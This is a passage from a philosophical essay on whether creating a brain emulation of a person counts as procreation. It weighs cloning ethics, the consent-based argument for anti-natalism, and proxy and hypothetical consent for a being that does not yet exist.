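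The maker's control over the emulation's surroundings strengthens the comparison with having a child, because people are usually responsible for what they control. Parents choose a home and perhaps a school, while an emulation's maker can choose almost everything it sees, whom it meets and how fast it thinks. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* quotes Schwitzgebel and Garza's 2015 suggestion that the makers of AI might have obligations like those of "parent to child or god to creature", and in controlling surroundings the maker is closer to the god.

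### The clone's missing consent

People have already argued at length about reproducing oneself, in the debate over human cloning. In 1997 Ian Wilmut and his colleagues announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, whom they had cloned by putting the nucleus of an adult sheep's cell into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. Brock reports that they failed 276 times first. A human clone made this way would be what Brock calls a "later twin" of the person cloned, with the same genes but a different upbringing.

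Brock defends a presumptive right to use cloning as part of reproductive freedom, which he bases on people's interest in determining their own lives. But he adds that the more a choice determines someone else's nature, the more weight that person's interests should have. Self-emulation is an extreme case by this standard, because Mara's decision fixes the emulation's memories and character as well as the design of its brain.

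Brock accepted that nobody can obtain a clone's informed consent to being created, but he did not count this against cloning in particular, since nobody else consents to being created either. The President's Council on Bioethics agreed that cloners cannot ask permission, but argued that this obliges them to make a compelling case for going ahead at all, because they would knowingly put a new human being at exceptional risk. It added that consent in research is partly meant to protect the weak from the powerful, and that this purpose remains when the weaker party cannot consent.

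This disagreement is mostly about risk. Brock also thought it too early to say whether the dangers to a clone would be acceptable, though he would not require cloning to be safer than sexual reproduction. If cloning were equally safe, the Council's argument from consent would be much weaker, and its members would have to rely on their other objections.

The first emulations would probably be very risky, and their failures would be worse than those of the first attempts at human cloning. Brock expected most failed cloning attempts to produce embryos that died long before most people would consider them persons, whereas a failed emulation might be an adult mind in pain. The Council argued that researchers could not ethically find out whether cloning was safe, because every trial would put a child at risk. Critics had said the same about in vitro fertilization before it became routine. The Council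 replied that the good results of in vitro fertilization did not prove the first attempts ethical. By the same reasoning, a happy first emulation would not prove that making it was ethical.

Some members of the Council also objected that cloning is a form of manufacture. Parents who conceive a child accept somebody they have not designed, whereas cloners select an entire genome in advance. Emulation would mean selecting an entire mind. Brock answers that a being's worth depends on its nature, not on how it came about. This is a good answer about the worth of a clone or emulation, but it does not show that the makers will respect that worth, especially if they ordered the being for a purpose.

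Defenders of cloning often reassured people that clones would grow up to be different from their originals. Kamm (2012), in *Cloning and Harm to Offspring*, considers this true but misplaced. Even if everyone had the same genes and traits, each person would deserve respect as a self-conscious being who can respond to reasons, and each would be "not replaceable to himself". Kamm's argument suits emulations better than the usual reassurance does, because Mara's emulation is almost exactly like her in its first second but would still lose everything if someone deleted it.

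### The right to an open future

In 1980 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. As Millum explains in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, some rights, such as religious freedom, belong to adults who can choose for themselves. Children cannot exercise these rights yet, but other people can violate them in advance, so Feinberg described them as rights held in trust until the child grows up. An infant who cannot walk already has the right, in this sense, to walk down the street, and somebody who cut off its legs would violate that right. Dena Davis gives the example of sterilizing a child, which would violate the child's future right to reproduce. In *Genetic Dilemmas and the Child's Right to an Open Future* (1997), she discusses parents with a disability who request help in having a child who shares it.

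Brock describes a related objection to cloning that Hans Jonas made in 1974. A clone is a later twin, who sees someone with the same genes already living out choices that she has yet to make, whereas ordinary identical twins start life together and neither knows in advance how the other will live. Jonas thought that this would destroy the spontaneity a person needs to create a life of her own, and he defended a "right to ignorance" about one's future.

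Brock replies that the clone's future is open, because genes do not settle how people live. Suppose Brock drives down a clone's street in a car exactly like the clone's. The clone may think that Brock has stolen his car and give up his plans for the day, but Brock has not violated his property rights. In the same way, a clone who wrongly believes that his fate is settled may suffer, which is a reason against cloning, but nobody has taken his future away. NBAC's *Ethical Considerations*, which draws on Brock's paper, also lists a diminished sense of individuality and autonomy among the possible harms. The President's Council gave this danger more weight and thought that a clone's perception of the earlier person's life could limit his independence whether or not genes settle how he lives.

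Jonas's description fits Mara's emulation badly if the clinic runs it soon after the scan. The emulation remembers her past choices as its own, and it and the living Mara face the future at about the same time, like ordinary twins. But if the clinic stored the scan for twenty years before running it, the emulation could look up whom Mara married, when she fell ill and what she came to regret. Brock's reply would be weaker in this case, because someone with Mara's memories and character has far better grounds than a clone for expecting to choose as she did. Even so, the emulation could choose differently from what it predicts. It could read about Mara's regrets and avoid repeating her choices, just as Brock thinks a younger twin could learn from an older one's mistakes.

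Taken literally, Feinberg's right hardly applies to the emulation, because nobody needs to hold rights in trust for an adult who can exercise them as soon as it runs. If the clinic has signed a contract committing the emulation to ten years of work, the wrong is that an adult wakes up and is not allowed to leave, and ordinary rights against forced labor are enough to condemn that.

This agrees with Millum's general criticism of the right to an open future. He argues that respecting someone's autonomy means respecting what that person decides now, so a child's future autonomy does not require parents to leave choices open today. He also thinks the examples of amputation and sterilization mislead, because both injure a child's body, which is wrong whether or not the child has such a right. *No right to an open future* concludes that the justified claims people make by appealing to this right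 rest on the child's interests or on other rights.

The emulation provides a cleaner test than sterilization because nobody has injured it. Suppose Mara was hoping for a baby when she signed. The emulation wakes up with the same hope but no body to fulfil it. That seems a serious loss, and the frustrated hope is enough to explain why, which supports Millum. The emulation might regard making further copies as a substitute, but its makers would have reasons to forbid that. In the Emma example, OpenMind expects to restrict her procreative freedom because she could endanger humanity.

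Much of what parents are supposed to leave open for a child is already settled for the emulation. Millum distinguishes a child's capacities, skills, options and preferences. Mara's emulation starts with her skills and preferences, along with her profession and perhaps a religion. It did not choose them, but it does not experience them as imposed, because it had no earlier preferences for them to override. Its makers can still leave its options open, including whether to stop living as Mara did.

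Davis (2009), in *The Parental Investment Factor and the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that parents who spend a lot of money and effort to get a child with particular traits are likely to feel entitled to the result. A scientist who spends her savings on an emulation so that it can finish her research may likewise be upset if it prefers to paint. The emulation would have the right to paint, and her disappointment would give her no claim on its time.

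### Two runs in lockstep

Some cases test whether the definition of procreation covers the right acts. Suppose the clinic starts two emulations from Mara's file on separate computers and gives them exactly the same inputs, so that they have the same thoughts at the same moments. Has the clinic created one person or two?

The physicist Adrian Kent has studied the value of such repetitions. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines Alice, who is 21 and dying of a disease that has spared her brain. Scientists can scan her and run the rest of her life as an emulation N times, or they can do this once each for N different people. Nobody outside observes the emulations, and all of Alice's runs draw on the same stored list of random numbers, so they are exact repeats. Let each life have a positive value V, and let W be the value of running Alice's life N times. Kent considers three possibilities:

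- If values simply add up, W = NV.
- If repeats are worth less than different lives, which Kent calls replication inferiority, W < NV.
- If repeats add nothing, which he calls replication futility, W = V.

If we simply add up the value of each life, making N copies of Alice is better than emulating N different people, because one scan is cheaper than N scans. Kent finds it hard to believe that a universe with a billion identical Alices is as good as one with a billion different people. He might be happy to hear that he would get an extra year of life as an emulation, but he would be little more grateful to hear that the same year would also be run elsewhere. He sees no good reason to distinguish between running the copies at once and running them one after another.

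Kent assumes that the emulations are all Alice and asks about value, but on the new-person view the clinic needs to know how many people it has made. Kent notes that replication futility is compatible with different answers. The repeated lives may be distinct but the repeats have no value, or there may be only one life, because experience depends on the processing of information and not on how many machines do it. Even what counts as one machine is hard to say. If we thought of every wire in a computer as several thinner wires side by side, the computer could count as several computers running in step.

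If the two identical runs are distinct lives, the clinic has procreated twice, whether or not the second life has any value. If they are one life, starting the second computer creates nobody until the runs diverge. A technician who then shows one emulation a different picture would bring a second person into existence. The oddity of calling this procreation comes from the claim that two running emulations were one person.

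Small errors make the one-life view harder to apply. Kent argues that if a pixel in Alice's vision briefly has a slightly different shade in one run, the value of the runs can hardly change. This is plausible because value comes in degrees, but there cannot be slightly more than one Alice, so defenders of the one-life view need to specify how large a difference makes a second Alice. Kent also considers only lives worth having. If Mara's emulation were in agony, replication futility would imply that a thousand identical runs were no worse than one, which is much harder to accept. Until someone settles the matter, a clinic should count two emulations as two people, because overlooking someone who is suffering is worse than counting the same person twice.

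### Ten seconds, and a file that nobody runs

Suppose the technicians run Mara's emulation for ten seconds to check that it works, and then delete it. If it was conscious, running it was procreation, because this created a new subject for whom those seconds could be pleasant or terrifying. If it ran at a thousand times the speed of a brain, it may also have had nearly three hours of experience in that time.

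Rothblatt regards short runs as a precaution. She suggests that ethics committees could first permit "a small sliver of consciousness" for a short time and approve longer tests if it showed no pain or fear, much as drug trials begin with small doses. But a volunteer in a drug trial normally goes on living afterwards, while the emulation may be deleted. *Creating Human Beings* argues that death does relatively little harm to a fetus that has become sentient, because the fetus has only weak psychological connections to its possible future. Mara's emulation has strong ones. It expects to see her family and finish her book, so deleting it after ten seconds could harm it much more than its short life suggests. Mara may finish the book herself, but the emulation would still lose the evening it was looking forward to. If the technicians save its final state and resume it later, the pause might be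 no worse than a dreamless sleep.

The easiest case is a scan that stays in storage, where nobody has procreated because no subject exists. The same chapter holds that death does not harm a fetus that is not yet sentient, and a stored scan has even less claim to protection, since it will never develop on its own. Deleting it might wrong Mara, who has an interest in what happens to the record of her brain, but on the new-person view it would wrong nobody else.

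Storing the file gives whoever holds it the power to procreate later, much as freezing an embryo does, but neither Mara's signature nor her scan creates anyone. If she cancels before the technicians start the software and the clinic runs the file anyway, the clinic, not Mara, has procreated.

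## The argument that nobody can consent to being brought into existence

On the new-person view, the technicians who run Mara's file bring somebody into existence without asking that person first. Parents do the same, and most people see nothing wrong with it. A few philosophers think the lack of consent is a serious objection to having children at all. Some parts of their argument, which was written about babies, work better for emulations and others work worse.

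The argument comes mainly from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm*, published in *Legal Theory* in 1999. In a wrongful life suit, a child with a serious condition sues someone, often a doctor, whose carelessness led to the child's birth. Courts have mostly been reluctant to award damages, partly because they would have to compare the child's life with not existing. Shiffrin wanted the law to hold people liable more often. To argue for this, she needed an account of when one person may harm another without consent, and ordinary procreation is hard to justify under her account.

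### The argument in five steps

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Whoever creates a person exposes that person to serious and lasting harms, which the person cannot escape without great cost.
2. The person has not consented to these harms and could not have done so.
3. It is wrong to impose such harms on people without their consent, unless this spares them a greater harm.
4. Creating people does not spare them a greater harm, because nobody suffers from never having existed.
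5. So it is wrong to create people.

The conclusion is a form of anti-natalism, the view that bringing new people, or new sentient beings, into existence is always or almost always wrong. Most of the argument comes from Shiffrin, but she does not accept the conclusion. She thinks that imposing burdens without consent can be "morally problematic but not always impermissible", and that people may have children if they commit to sharing or relieving the burdens the children will bear.

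Gerald Harrison and Julia Tanner do accept the conclusion, in *Better Not to Have Children* (2011). They start from a default rule that you should not do something that will significantly affect someone if you cannot get that person's consent. They allow exceptions, such as pushing a stranger out of the way of a falling piano, because the push saves the stranger from great harm. But you may not slip a recreational drug into a friend's tea, even if you know your friend would enjoy the experience and would never take the drug voluntarily. Harrison and Tanner think that creating a child is more like drugging the friend than pushing the stranger.

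Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, turns Shiffrin's remarks into an exact principle, building on a paper from 2012. A person may knowingly do non-trivial harm to someone who has not consented if, and only if:

- the person reasonably expects to relieve or save the other from a harm that the other already faces or will face, and
- the harm imposed is smaller than the harm averted.

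Nobody who creates a child can meet the first condition. Singh leaves out Shiffrin's requirement to relieve the child's burdens because he doubts that later actions can make a harmful act permissible. He concludes that parents need a better justification than the usual one, that their children would have agreed, but he does not condemn all procreation.

### Broken arms and gold cubes

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which Shiffrin supports with examples. A rescuer may break a drowning woman's arm if that is the only way to save her, even though she is in no state to agree. But if a patient is unconscious and in no danger, a doctor who broke her arm to give her a supernormal memory would wrong her, even if the memory was worth far more to her than a few weeks in plaster. Shiffrin thinks the same about breaking her arm to give her encyclopaedic knowledge, twenty extra IQ points,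 or the ability to eat and drink to excess without side effects.

Shiffrin calls goods like these pure benefits, meaning goods other than the removal or prevention of harm. The patient could reasonably choose to have her own arm broken for a better memory, so the doctor's mistake was making that choice for her.

In Shiffrin's best-known example, a rich man called Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a nearby island, who are already comfortable. He cannot visit them or ask what they think, so he makes a hundred cubes of gold, each worth $5 million, and drops them from his plane. He takes care not to hit anybody, but he knows a falling cube could maim or kill. Most of the islanders are surprised and pleased. One cube hits a man called Unlucky and breaks his arm. Unlucky keeps the gold and may well be better off overall.

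Shiffrin's stronger conclusion is that Wealthy acted wrongly, because he put people at risk without their consent when he was not protecting them from something worse. Her weaker conclusion is that even if he was allowed to drop the gold, he is responsible for the broken arm and cannot say that the gold already compensates for it. The weaker conclusion is enough for Shiffrin's legal argument, but anti-natalists need the stronger one. If only the weaker one is true, a clinic may start Mara's emulation but is responsible for whatever the emulation suffers.

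One difference between Wealthy's case and procreation is that only one of his hundred cubes injured anybody, while everyone who lives long enough gets ill, loses people and dies. Parents therefore gamble on how bad the harm will be. The philosopher Rivka Weinberg, whose book *The Risk of a Lifetime* treats procreation as sometimes permissible, also describes it as imposing a risk, since a child's life may not go well. According to a review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, she thinks this calls for caution and restraint.

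Second, Unlucky was already living on the island and would have had an ordinary day, uninjured, if Wealthy had stayed at home. Mara's emulation would not have existed if the clinic had left the file alone. This weakens the complaint against the clinic, because it did not interrupt a life that was going well, but it also weakens the clinic's defence, because nobody would have been deprived of anything if it had not run the emulation.

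### Harm as a gap between a life and a will

The argument needs an account of harm on which creating people can harm them. On a comparative account, an act harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before, or worse off than you would otherwise have been. Both tests are hard to apply to someone who did not exist before and would not have existed otherwise. Shiffrin's non-comparative account identifies harms with conditions that are bad in themselves, such as broken limbs, disabilities, pain, significant losses and death. On this account, a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while saving her both harms and benefits her, while a comparative account may imply that he did not harm her.

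Shiffrin also says that these harmful conditions all open a gap between a person's life and her will, so that she endures what happens to her instead of directing it. Choosing a harm can partly or completely close the gap. A climber who is cold and exhausted on a mountain she chose to climb is in a different position from someone whom kidnappers left there.

This account gives an odd result for Mara's emulation, which remembers choosing its situation. If the gap between a person's will and their life closes whenever the two happen to fit, the emulation's memory of choosing helps close it. But then engineers could also avoid harming a mind by designing it to welcome drudgery, which is hard to believe. It seems more likely that the person must actually have made the choice, and on the new-person view the emulation did not.

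The emulation's other memories widen the gap, because it wakes up attached to a life that belongs to Mara, whereas a newborn has no plans that could be frustrated. So if Shiffrin is right about harm, an emulation could be worse off in its first minute than a baby, even if nobody has treated it badly.

### When there is nobody to ask

One objection to the argument is that consent does not apply to creating someone. A surgeon who operates without asking ignores a patient who was entitled to decide. But before the software runs, there is no emulation whose consent the clinic could seek, so on this view it makes no sense to fault the clinic for not asking.

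Harrison and Tanner reply that being unable to get consent for an act does not make the act permissible. Nobody can consent to being tortured against his will, since the torture would then not be against his will, but such torture is still impermissible. The example fits procreation poorly because the torturer's victim exists and refuses, and the refusal is a large part of what makes the torture wrong. An emulation that has not been started has neither agreed nor refused. Wealthy's case is closer because he also has no way of asking the islanders, although they already exist and have opinions.

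A better reply is that an act can wrong someone who does not exist until later. Suppose a technician carelessly sets up the simulated body so that every movement hurts, and the emulation starts the next day, in agony. It plainly has a complaint against him, and he could not answer it by pointing out that the emulation did not exist when he did the work. Similarly, a builder who knowingly puts a rotten beam in a nursery wrongs the child it falls on, even if the parents had not yet conceived that child.

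Some people go further and deny that creation affects the person created at all, because there was no earlier state for it to change. Harrison and Tanner answer that, if this were right, parents could knowingly create a child who would live in constant pain without affecting anyone for the worse. Parents also could not say that they had given their child anything good.

These replies show that someone who does not yet exist can still be wronged later, but they do not quite show that the emulation has a claim to have been asked. The careless technician could have respected its claim not to be in pain by doing his work properly. But the clinic could have respected a claim to be asked only by not creating the emulation. Nobody would then have had the claim, which makes a right to be asked about one's own creation rather strange.

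The argument does not need a consent right. Consent can justify a serious harm, and so can saving someone from something worse. A harm with neither justification needs some other one, whether or not anyone ignored the victim's wishes. Singh argues roughly this in response to Weinberg, who thinks that parents may act paternalistically because children do not have consent rights. He replies that people who impose serious harm need an adequate reason, whatever rights the child has. He also remarks that what finally counts against procreation is that the harms are more than trivial.

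Weinberg's reply would in any case apply to fewer decisions about an emulation than about a baby. Since the emulation begins as an adult, its makers could appeal to its lack of consent rights only when they start it, and they would need its consent for whatever they did to it after that.

### Harmless gifts and harmful ones

Another objection is that the third premise is too strict, because people often rightly impose small harms on each other for pure benefits. Singh tests this with a story about tourists asleep on a train in a rainforest. Only the tour leader is awake to see an extraordinary sunset, which will be over before he can go through the carriages waking everyone. Every seat and bunk is electrified, so he presses a button that gives all the passengers a mild shock, and they wake up in time to see it.

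Missing a sunset is not a harm, so the tour leader hurt his passengers for a pure benefit. Yet it would be churlish of them to complain. Singh can accept this because his principle covers only non-trivial harm. If the tour leader raised the voltage enough that it might burn and scar people, he could no longer expect all of them to approve. Life involves illnesses, accidents and bereavements, so it is more like the high-voltage case.

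Singh adds that the tour leader would also have to wipe his passengers' minds for the story to match procreation, because being born is unlike waking up to continue a journey. That change isn't needed for emulation, since Mara's emulation would experience its start as waking up in the middle of a life. The comparison is therefore closer, but no more favourable to the clinic, because a passenger who wakes on the train still has her ticket, her luggage and somebody waiting at the station, while the emulation has only memories of such things.

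Some cases challenge the third premise more than the sunset does. Parents make teenagers stay in and study, and governments tax cigarettes to discourage smoking. Both restrict people for their own good, often against their wishes. Singh replies that these measures prevent harm, since a poor education can damage a person's whole life and smoking causes disease. He argues that clearly acceptable paternalism generally prevents harm.

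That answer works for cigarettes but is less convincing for a father who takes his small daughter skiing, knowing that children sometimes break their legs. He takes her because skiing is wonderful, and it would be a stretch to say that he is saving her from the harm of a childhood without it. If we did say that, almost any benefit could count as preventing the harm of going without it, so few pure benefits would be left and Shiffrin's distinction would rarely matter. It seems better to admit that parents may sometimes risk a serious injury for a pure benefit.

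This admission damages the principle as Singh states it, but the anti-natalist may still have enough of an argument left. A broken leg heals, the risk is small, and the girl can refuse to go again, whereas the harms in the first premise are serious, lasting and hard to escape. Someone could therefore allow the skiing trip and still object to creating people. But they would have to replace the exact principle with a vaguer judgement about how much harm is too much, and people who think most lives are very good will make that judgement differently.

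The philosopher David DeGrazia makes a different reply, which Singh mentions in passing. DeGrazia argues that parents usually expose their children to harms, along with the chance of great benefits, rather than impose harms on them. Singh thinks this distinction deserves more discussion but does not remove the need for a justification. The distinction also helps the makers of emulations less than it helps parents, because the makers control much more of an emulation's surroundings than parents do of a child's, and so will cause many of the bad things that happen to it.

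The same control might let them avoid most of these harms. Singh thinks even many anti-natalists would permit procreation if the harms of a typical life were trivial enough, though he says no life's harms are that trivial. An emulation need not catch infections or break bones, and engineers could perhaps reduce its pain. The first premise seems secure for human beings, but for emulations it would depend partly on how they were engineered.

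But the engineers could not remove every serious harm and still have an emulation of Mara. Her grief for her mother is part of what the scan recorded. If they edited out her capacity to grieve or to miss her husband, the resulting mind would be more comfortable but less like hers.

The dispute over human procreation remains open. In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) reviews recent replies to the argument. Some philosophers reject the rule against harming people who are not otherwise at risk of something worse. Others say that procreation does not break this rule, either because parents may act paternalistically or because they can infer that the child would consent. Still others hold that parents may procreate if they compensate their children or do enough to minimize the harms. Magnusson argues that all these replies are weaker than they first appear and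 that the consent argument remains a serious challenge.

Magnusson describes the argument as concluding that procreation is always morally problematic. This is more modest than the claim that it is always wrong, and more plausible, because it lets good reasons outweigh the objection. DeGrazia, for instance, thinks the harms to a child must be weighed against the parents' freedom to decide whether to have one. A couple who have longed for a baby may have strong reasons, while a clinic that wants a bookkeeper has much weaker ones. Mara's reasons would fall somewhere in between, depending on why she signed.

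### Rescuing Mara or creating somebody

The distinction between rescue and pure benefit matters most when Mara is dying. Suppose first that the emulation would be Mara. She faces death, which is on Shiffrin's list of harms. As an emulation she will lose her body and perhaps much else, but if life in a computer is bearable, these losses are smaller than losing all her remaining years. Starting the emulation then meets both of Singh's conditions. It is like breaking the drowning woman's arm, and the clinic also has Mara's consent.

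The clinic might not need Mara's consent. Suppose a car hits her the night before she was going to sign, and she arrives unconscious and close to death. If emulation would save her, the staff could proceed without her consent, as an emergency surgeon would, provided they had no reason to think she would object. They could also wrong her by scanning her and then never running the emulation.

If the emulation would be someone new, starting the software does not spare Mara the harm of death. The new person was in no danger, so the good things in its life are at most pure benefits to it, and they come with whatever goes badly in that life. Mara's signature, which may be unnecessary if the emulation would be Mara herself, is not enough here, because she could accept harms in exchange for pure benefits only on her own behalf. If the staff never ran the file, nobody would be worse off, except perhaps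 relatives who had hoped to talk to the emulation.

When Mara is healthy, starting the emulation rescues no one, whether the emulation is her or someone else. If it is her, she gets a second life she did not need, along with its burdens, which she may accept just as she could choose to have her arm broken in exchange for a better memory. If it is someone else, that being has the burdens without having accepted them.

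Since theories of identity disagree, the clinic will not know which of these descriptions is true of the dying Mara. It might try to weigh the odds. Let p be the probability that the emulation would be Mara, D the harm that her death would do her, and H the harm of life as an emulation. The clinic could then decide to go ahead whenever

pD > H.

This is a sensible test when all the harms and benefits fall on one person. A rescuer who is only fairly sure that a swimmer is drowning might use it to decide whether to break her arm, because she is also the person he may be saving. But if the emulation is not Mara, H falls on someone the clinic has not saved from anything, and using the test means weighing that person's suffering against Mara's chance of survival.

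The clinic is more like a surgeon who does not know which of two patients is under the sheet. The operation would save one but only injure the other, who is healthy. A decent surgeon would lift the sheet before operating, but the clinic cannot check who the emulation is, because asking it would only reveal what it remembers. If the clinic starts the software anyway, it should at least not call this simply a rescue, since it may be harming one person in the hope of saving another.

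Once an emulation is running, the argument no longer favours doing nothing. Harrison and Tanner stress that declining to start a life is very different from ending one, because somebody who exists has rights. Deleting even a briefly run emulation could deprive it of a future it expects, so keeping it running prevents a harm, even though starting it did not. Anyone who opposes starting emulations on these grounds therefore has a reason to protect the ones that exist, including any that are saved and paused.

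### An easy way to stop existing

The first premise is that people cannot escape life's harms without great sacrifice. Singh explains that the only complete escape is death, which is itself a harm. This matters because people are generally more willing to excuse an unrequested gift if the recipient can return it.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues in *A Cursory Rejection of Anti-Natalism* that life has virtually "free disposal", meaning that people can give it up at almost no cost. Since very few people take their own lives, he infers that almost everyone is glad to be alive. But people also stay alive because they fear dying, hope that things will improve, or know what their deaths would do to their families. Illness can also distort a person's judgement about whether to live, so a decision to die is not reliable evidence that a life was not worth having. Caplan's observation is some evidence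 that most people value their lives, but it does not show that life has free disposal.

An emulation's makers could remove some of these burdens by giving the emulation a command that stops the software immediately and painlessly. If the first premise depends on escape being frightening or painful, that premise would no longer be true of that emulation.

Whether the emulation would lose anything by leaving depends on whether a painless death is a harm. Followers of the ancient philosopher Epicurus think it is not, because the dead are not there to suffer from it, so on their view the emulation would lose nothing. But the same view undermines the case for rescuing the dying Mara. If a painless death would not harm her, the clinic cannot justify the burdens of emulation by saying that it saved her from one. Someone who defends emulation both as a rescue from death and as a gift the recipient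 can freely return has to explain why death would harm Mara but not the emulation.

One explanation is that death is bad to the extent that it deprives a person of a good future. Mara would lose years that she wanted, while an emulation whose future held only misery would lose little by stopping. If this is right, those with the most reason to leave lose the least by leaving, and the option to leave protects the emulation from the worst outcome, indefinite torment. That is a real improvement on the position of a human child. The option offers less protection to an emulation with a mixed life, which would lose a great deal by stopping and may still suffer badly if it stays.

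The exit also has to work in bad conditions. Some faults might leave an emulation in agony but too confused to give the command. If it can only ask a technician to stop the program, and it runs much faster than a brain, a minute's delay could mean many hours of pain. Because it has Mara's character, it may also share her dread of dying or her religious objection to suicide, which would make even a painless exit hard to choose.

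Unlike a human, an emulation could stop without dying. It could ask its makers to save its state and pause it until they had fixed whatever was wrong. The pause would harm it much less than death would if they kept their promise to wake it, but while paused it could not check on them or wake itself up.

Even giving the emulation a perfect way to stop existing would not change the second premise. Suppose some people carry a sleeping man to a party and leave the door unlocked. He has less to complain about than if they had locked him in, but they still brought him there without asking. If he is miserable, they can't excuse themselves by saying he was free to go. Makers who gave an emulation such an exit might be tempted to answer all its complaints the same way, even those about problems they could easily fix.

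## Consent by proxy, presumed consent and later approval

Surgeons operate on unconscious patients, and parents agree to vaccinations for babies. In such cases, something has to take the place of the consent that the patient or baby cannot give. On the new-person view, someone could appeal to three such substitutes to justify starting Mara's emulation.

Proxy consent is consent that an authorised person gives for someone who cannot decide. To rely on it, the clinic would have to show that somebody had authority over a being who did not exist yet, and used it for that being's sake. Hypothetical consent, also called presumed consent, is the consent the emulation would have given if anyone could have asked it. The clinic would have to show both that the emulation would have agreed and that hypothetical agreement can permit something that ordinarily requires actual agreement. Later endorsement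 is the emulation's approval of its own creation, given once it is running. That approval would have to be informed and free, and it would have to affect whether the earlier act of creating the emulation was right.

### A guardian for someone who is not there yet

Rothblatt proposes proxy consent in the same IEET essay that compares mindcloning to plastic surgery. She says parents can consent to experimental treatment for a newborn if they act in the baby's best interests and not mainly for the experiment's success. She thinks a medical review board, a certified "cyberpsychiatrist" or a lawyer could consent to a mindclone's awakening on the same terms, and could attach conditions. She answers people who complain that they did not ask to be born by arguing that nobody can have a right to decide this, because they would have to decide before they existed. Someone else therefore has to consent,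 as parents do implicitly.

The committee would approve the awakening in stages. Engineers would first build the capacity for moral reasoning, without consciousness, and test it in many simulations. Next they would add feelings that end in a "black box", where instruments could measure them but nobody would feel them. Then they would add the original's memories and habits of thought. Finally, they would connect these parts with a "consciousness bridge", which they would need approval to switch on. If their equipment later detected a serious problem, they would promptly put the mindclone into a sleep mode.

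This plan suits software that engineers assemble from parts. Mara's reasoning, feelings and memories, however, share the same tissue, so a scan of her brain would have no separate bridge to leave out. The engineers could perhaps run one region at a time, but nobody knows how much of a brain has to run before somebody is there to feel anything.

The black box also depends on the disputed theory that a being without a concept of itself cannot really suffer. Rothblatt, who takes this theory from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, accepts that pain without a self can "hurt like hell" but maintains that it is nobody's personal hurt. A committee that doubted this would want to give or refuse consent much earlier than she suggests. She also predicts that the first mindclones will arise with little or no formal protection, because regulators will think of them as "just code". If so, the emulations at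 greatest risk will have no guardian.

A guardian normally compares what will happen to a patient with and without treatment. Even a conscientious committee would have difficulty making this comparison for an emulation, because if it refuses consent, the emulation will not exist. The committee can still ask whether the emulation's life is likely to be good, who will be responsible if it isn't, and whether the emulation can leave. These questions are useful, but asking them is more like licensing an adoption agency than consenting for a patient.

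### Signing for future children

Pruss (2026), in *Antinatalism and proxy consent*, defends the idea that parents can consent for children who do not exist yet. When a child cannot consent to an operation, doctors normally ask the parents first. Perhaps parents can likewise consent, on a child's behalf, to the risks of being born.

An anti-natalist might reject proxy consent altogether, on the grounds that nobody should make such large decisions for someone else. Pruss answers that doctors would then have to let a child with a gangrenous leg die, even if the parents agreed to an amputation. He adds that the operation would be permissible even if the child were unconscious and would die without pain, so sparing the child a painful death is not its only justification.

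A more moderate anti-natalist might accept proxy consent, but only for children who already exist. Pruss replies that if nobody can consent for people who do not exist, then nobody can violate their autonomy either, and the complaint against parents fails. He thinks people can both violate the autonomy of those who do not yet exist and consent for them. Someone who built a robot to lie dormant for 25 years and then forcibly perform cosmetic surgery on a random 20-year-old would violate the autonomy of a person who had not been born when the robot was built. Parents who expected more children, and feared they would forget the paperwork, could sign one form for all their present and future children, permitting the amputation of a leg with untreatable gangrene.

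The anti-natalist could also say that parents may decide for a child but not for the adult the child will become. But decisions made for a child can affect the adult too, since losing a leg at three still affects a person at forty. Pruss points out that the restriction would also have a bizarre result. A couple would not ordinarily be allowed to have a child, but they would be if they learned that any child of theirs would die painlessly at four. A matching rule for emulations would let the clinic start an emulation too confused ever to make a decision, but not a lucid one.

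Pruss's examples answer the timing objection well. They are less helpful about how much a proxy may agree to. In both medical cases the leg would otherwise kill the child, so the amputation is a rescue, which Shiffrin allows without consent. A closer match for creation would be parents who let a surgeon break a healthy baby's arm to give the baby a supernormal memory, and few people think parents have that authority. The blanket form also takes effect only once a child exists and falls ill, whereas consent to being created must take effect before the child exists.

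A proxy for an emulation would also have authority for much less time than a parent does. Because the emulation starts as an adult, it is like a patient under anaesthetic, whose proxy's authority ends when the patient wakes up. At best, a proxy could consent to starting the emulation.

### When the proxy is the donor

Mara knows the emulation's character better than any committee could, which is a reason to make her its proxy. Parents also decide for their children while wanting something from them. But Rothblatt requires the proxy to put the patient's interests first, and Mara might not. The healthy Mara may want somebody to finish her book. The dying Mara wants to live, and if she expects to wake up in the computer, she is not thinking about another person's interests at all. She might accept a high risk of a dreadful life for a small chance of survival, which can be reasonable when the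 life is her own, but a guardian could not take that gamble with someone else's life.

Most parents also live with the results of their decision. If their child is miserable, they will have to look after the child. But Mara may never meet the emulation, and in the other version of the case she dies before it starts running.

An independent committee would not share Mara's motives, but it might have its own. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), which discusses how to choose the first person to emulate, starts from what people want the emulation to accomplish. It recommends a donor who has no mental disorders and can communicate how they feel. Those criteria probably protect the emulation too, since someone who can describe distress is easier to help. Still, a committee asked to find the best donor for a project has a reason to want the project to go ahead.

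A guardian who gains nothing from the launch and remains accountable afterwards would serve the emulation better. Mara can be a witness without also making the decision, so the guardian should ask her what frightens her, whom she would miss and what she could not bear.

### What the emulation would have said

If nobody is entitled to decide for the emulation, the clinic could try to work out what the emulation would have decided. Many parents probably assume that their children would have agreed to be born. Singh argues in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism* that this assumption cannot justify having children. He borrows a definition from the philosopher A. John Simmons, on which someone who consents gives another person a special right to act where normally only the consenter may. Consent can be express, like a signature, or tacit, as when a lecturer asks whether anyone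 objects to running late and nobody does. Hypothetical consent involves no act or omission by the person.

His argument has roughly these steps:

1. Parents who appeal to hypothetical consent must mean either what this particular child would choose, given its own aims, or what any reasonable person ought to choose.
2. They cannot rely on what this particular child would choose, because someone who does not exist has no preferences.
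3. What any reasonable person ought to choose can justify a serious harm only if the harm prevents a greater one.
4. Creating a child exposes it to serious harms and does not prevent greater ones.
5. So hypothetical consent cannot justify creating children.

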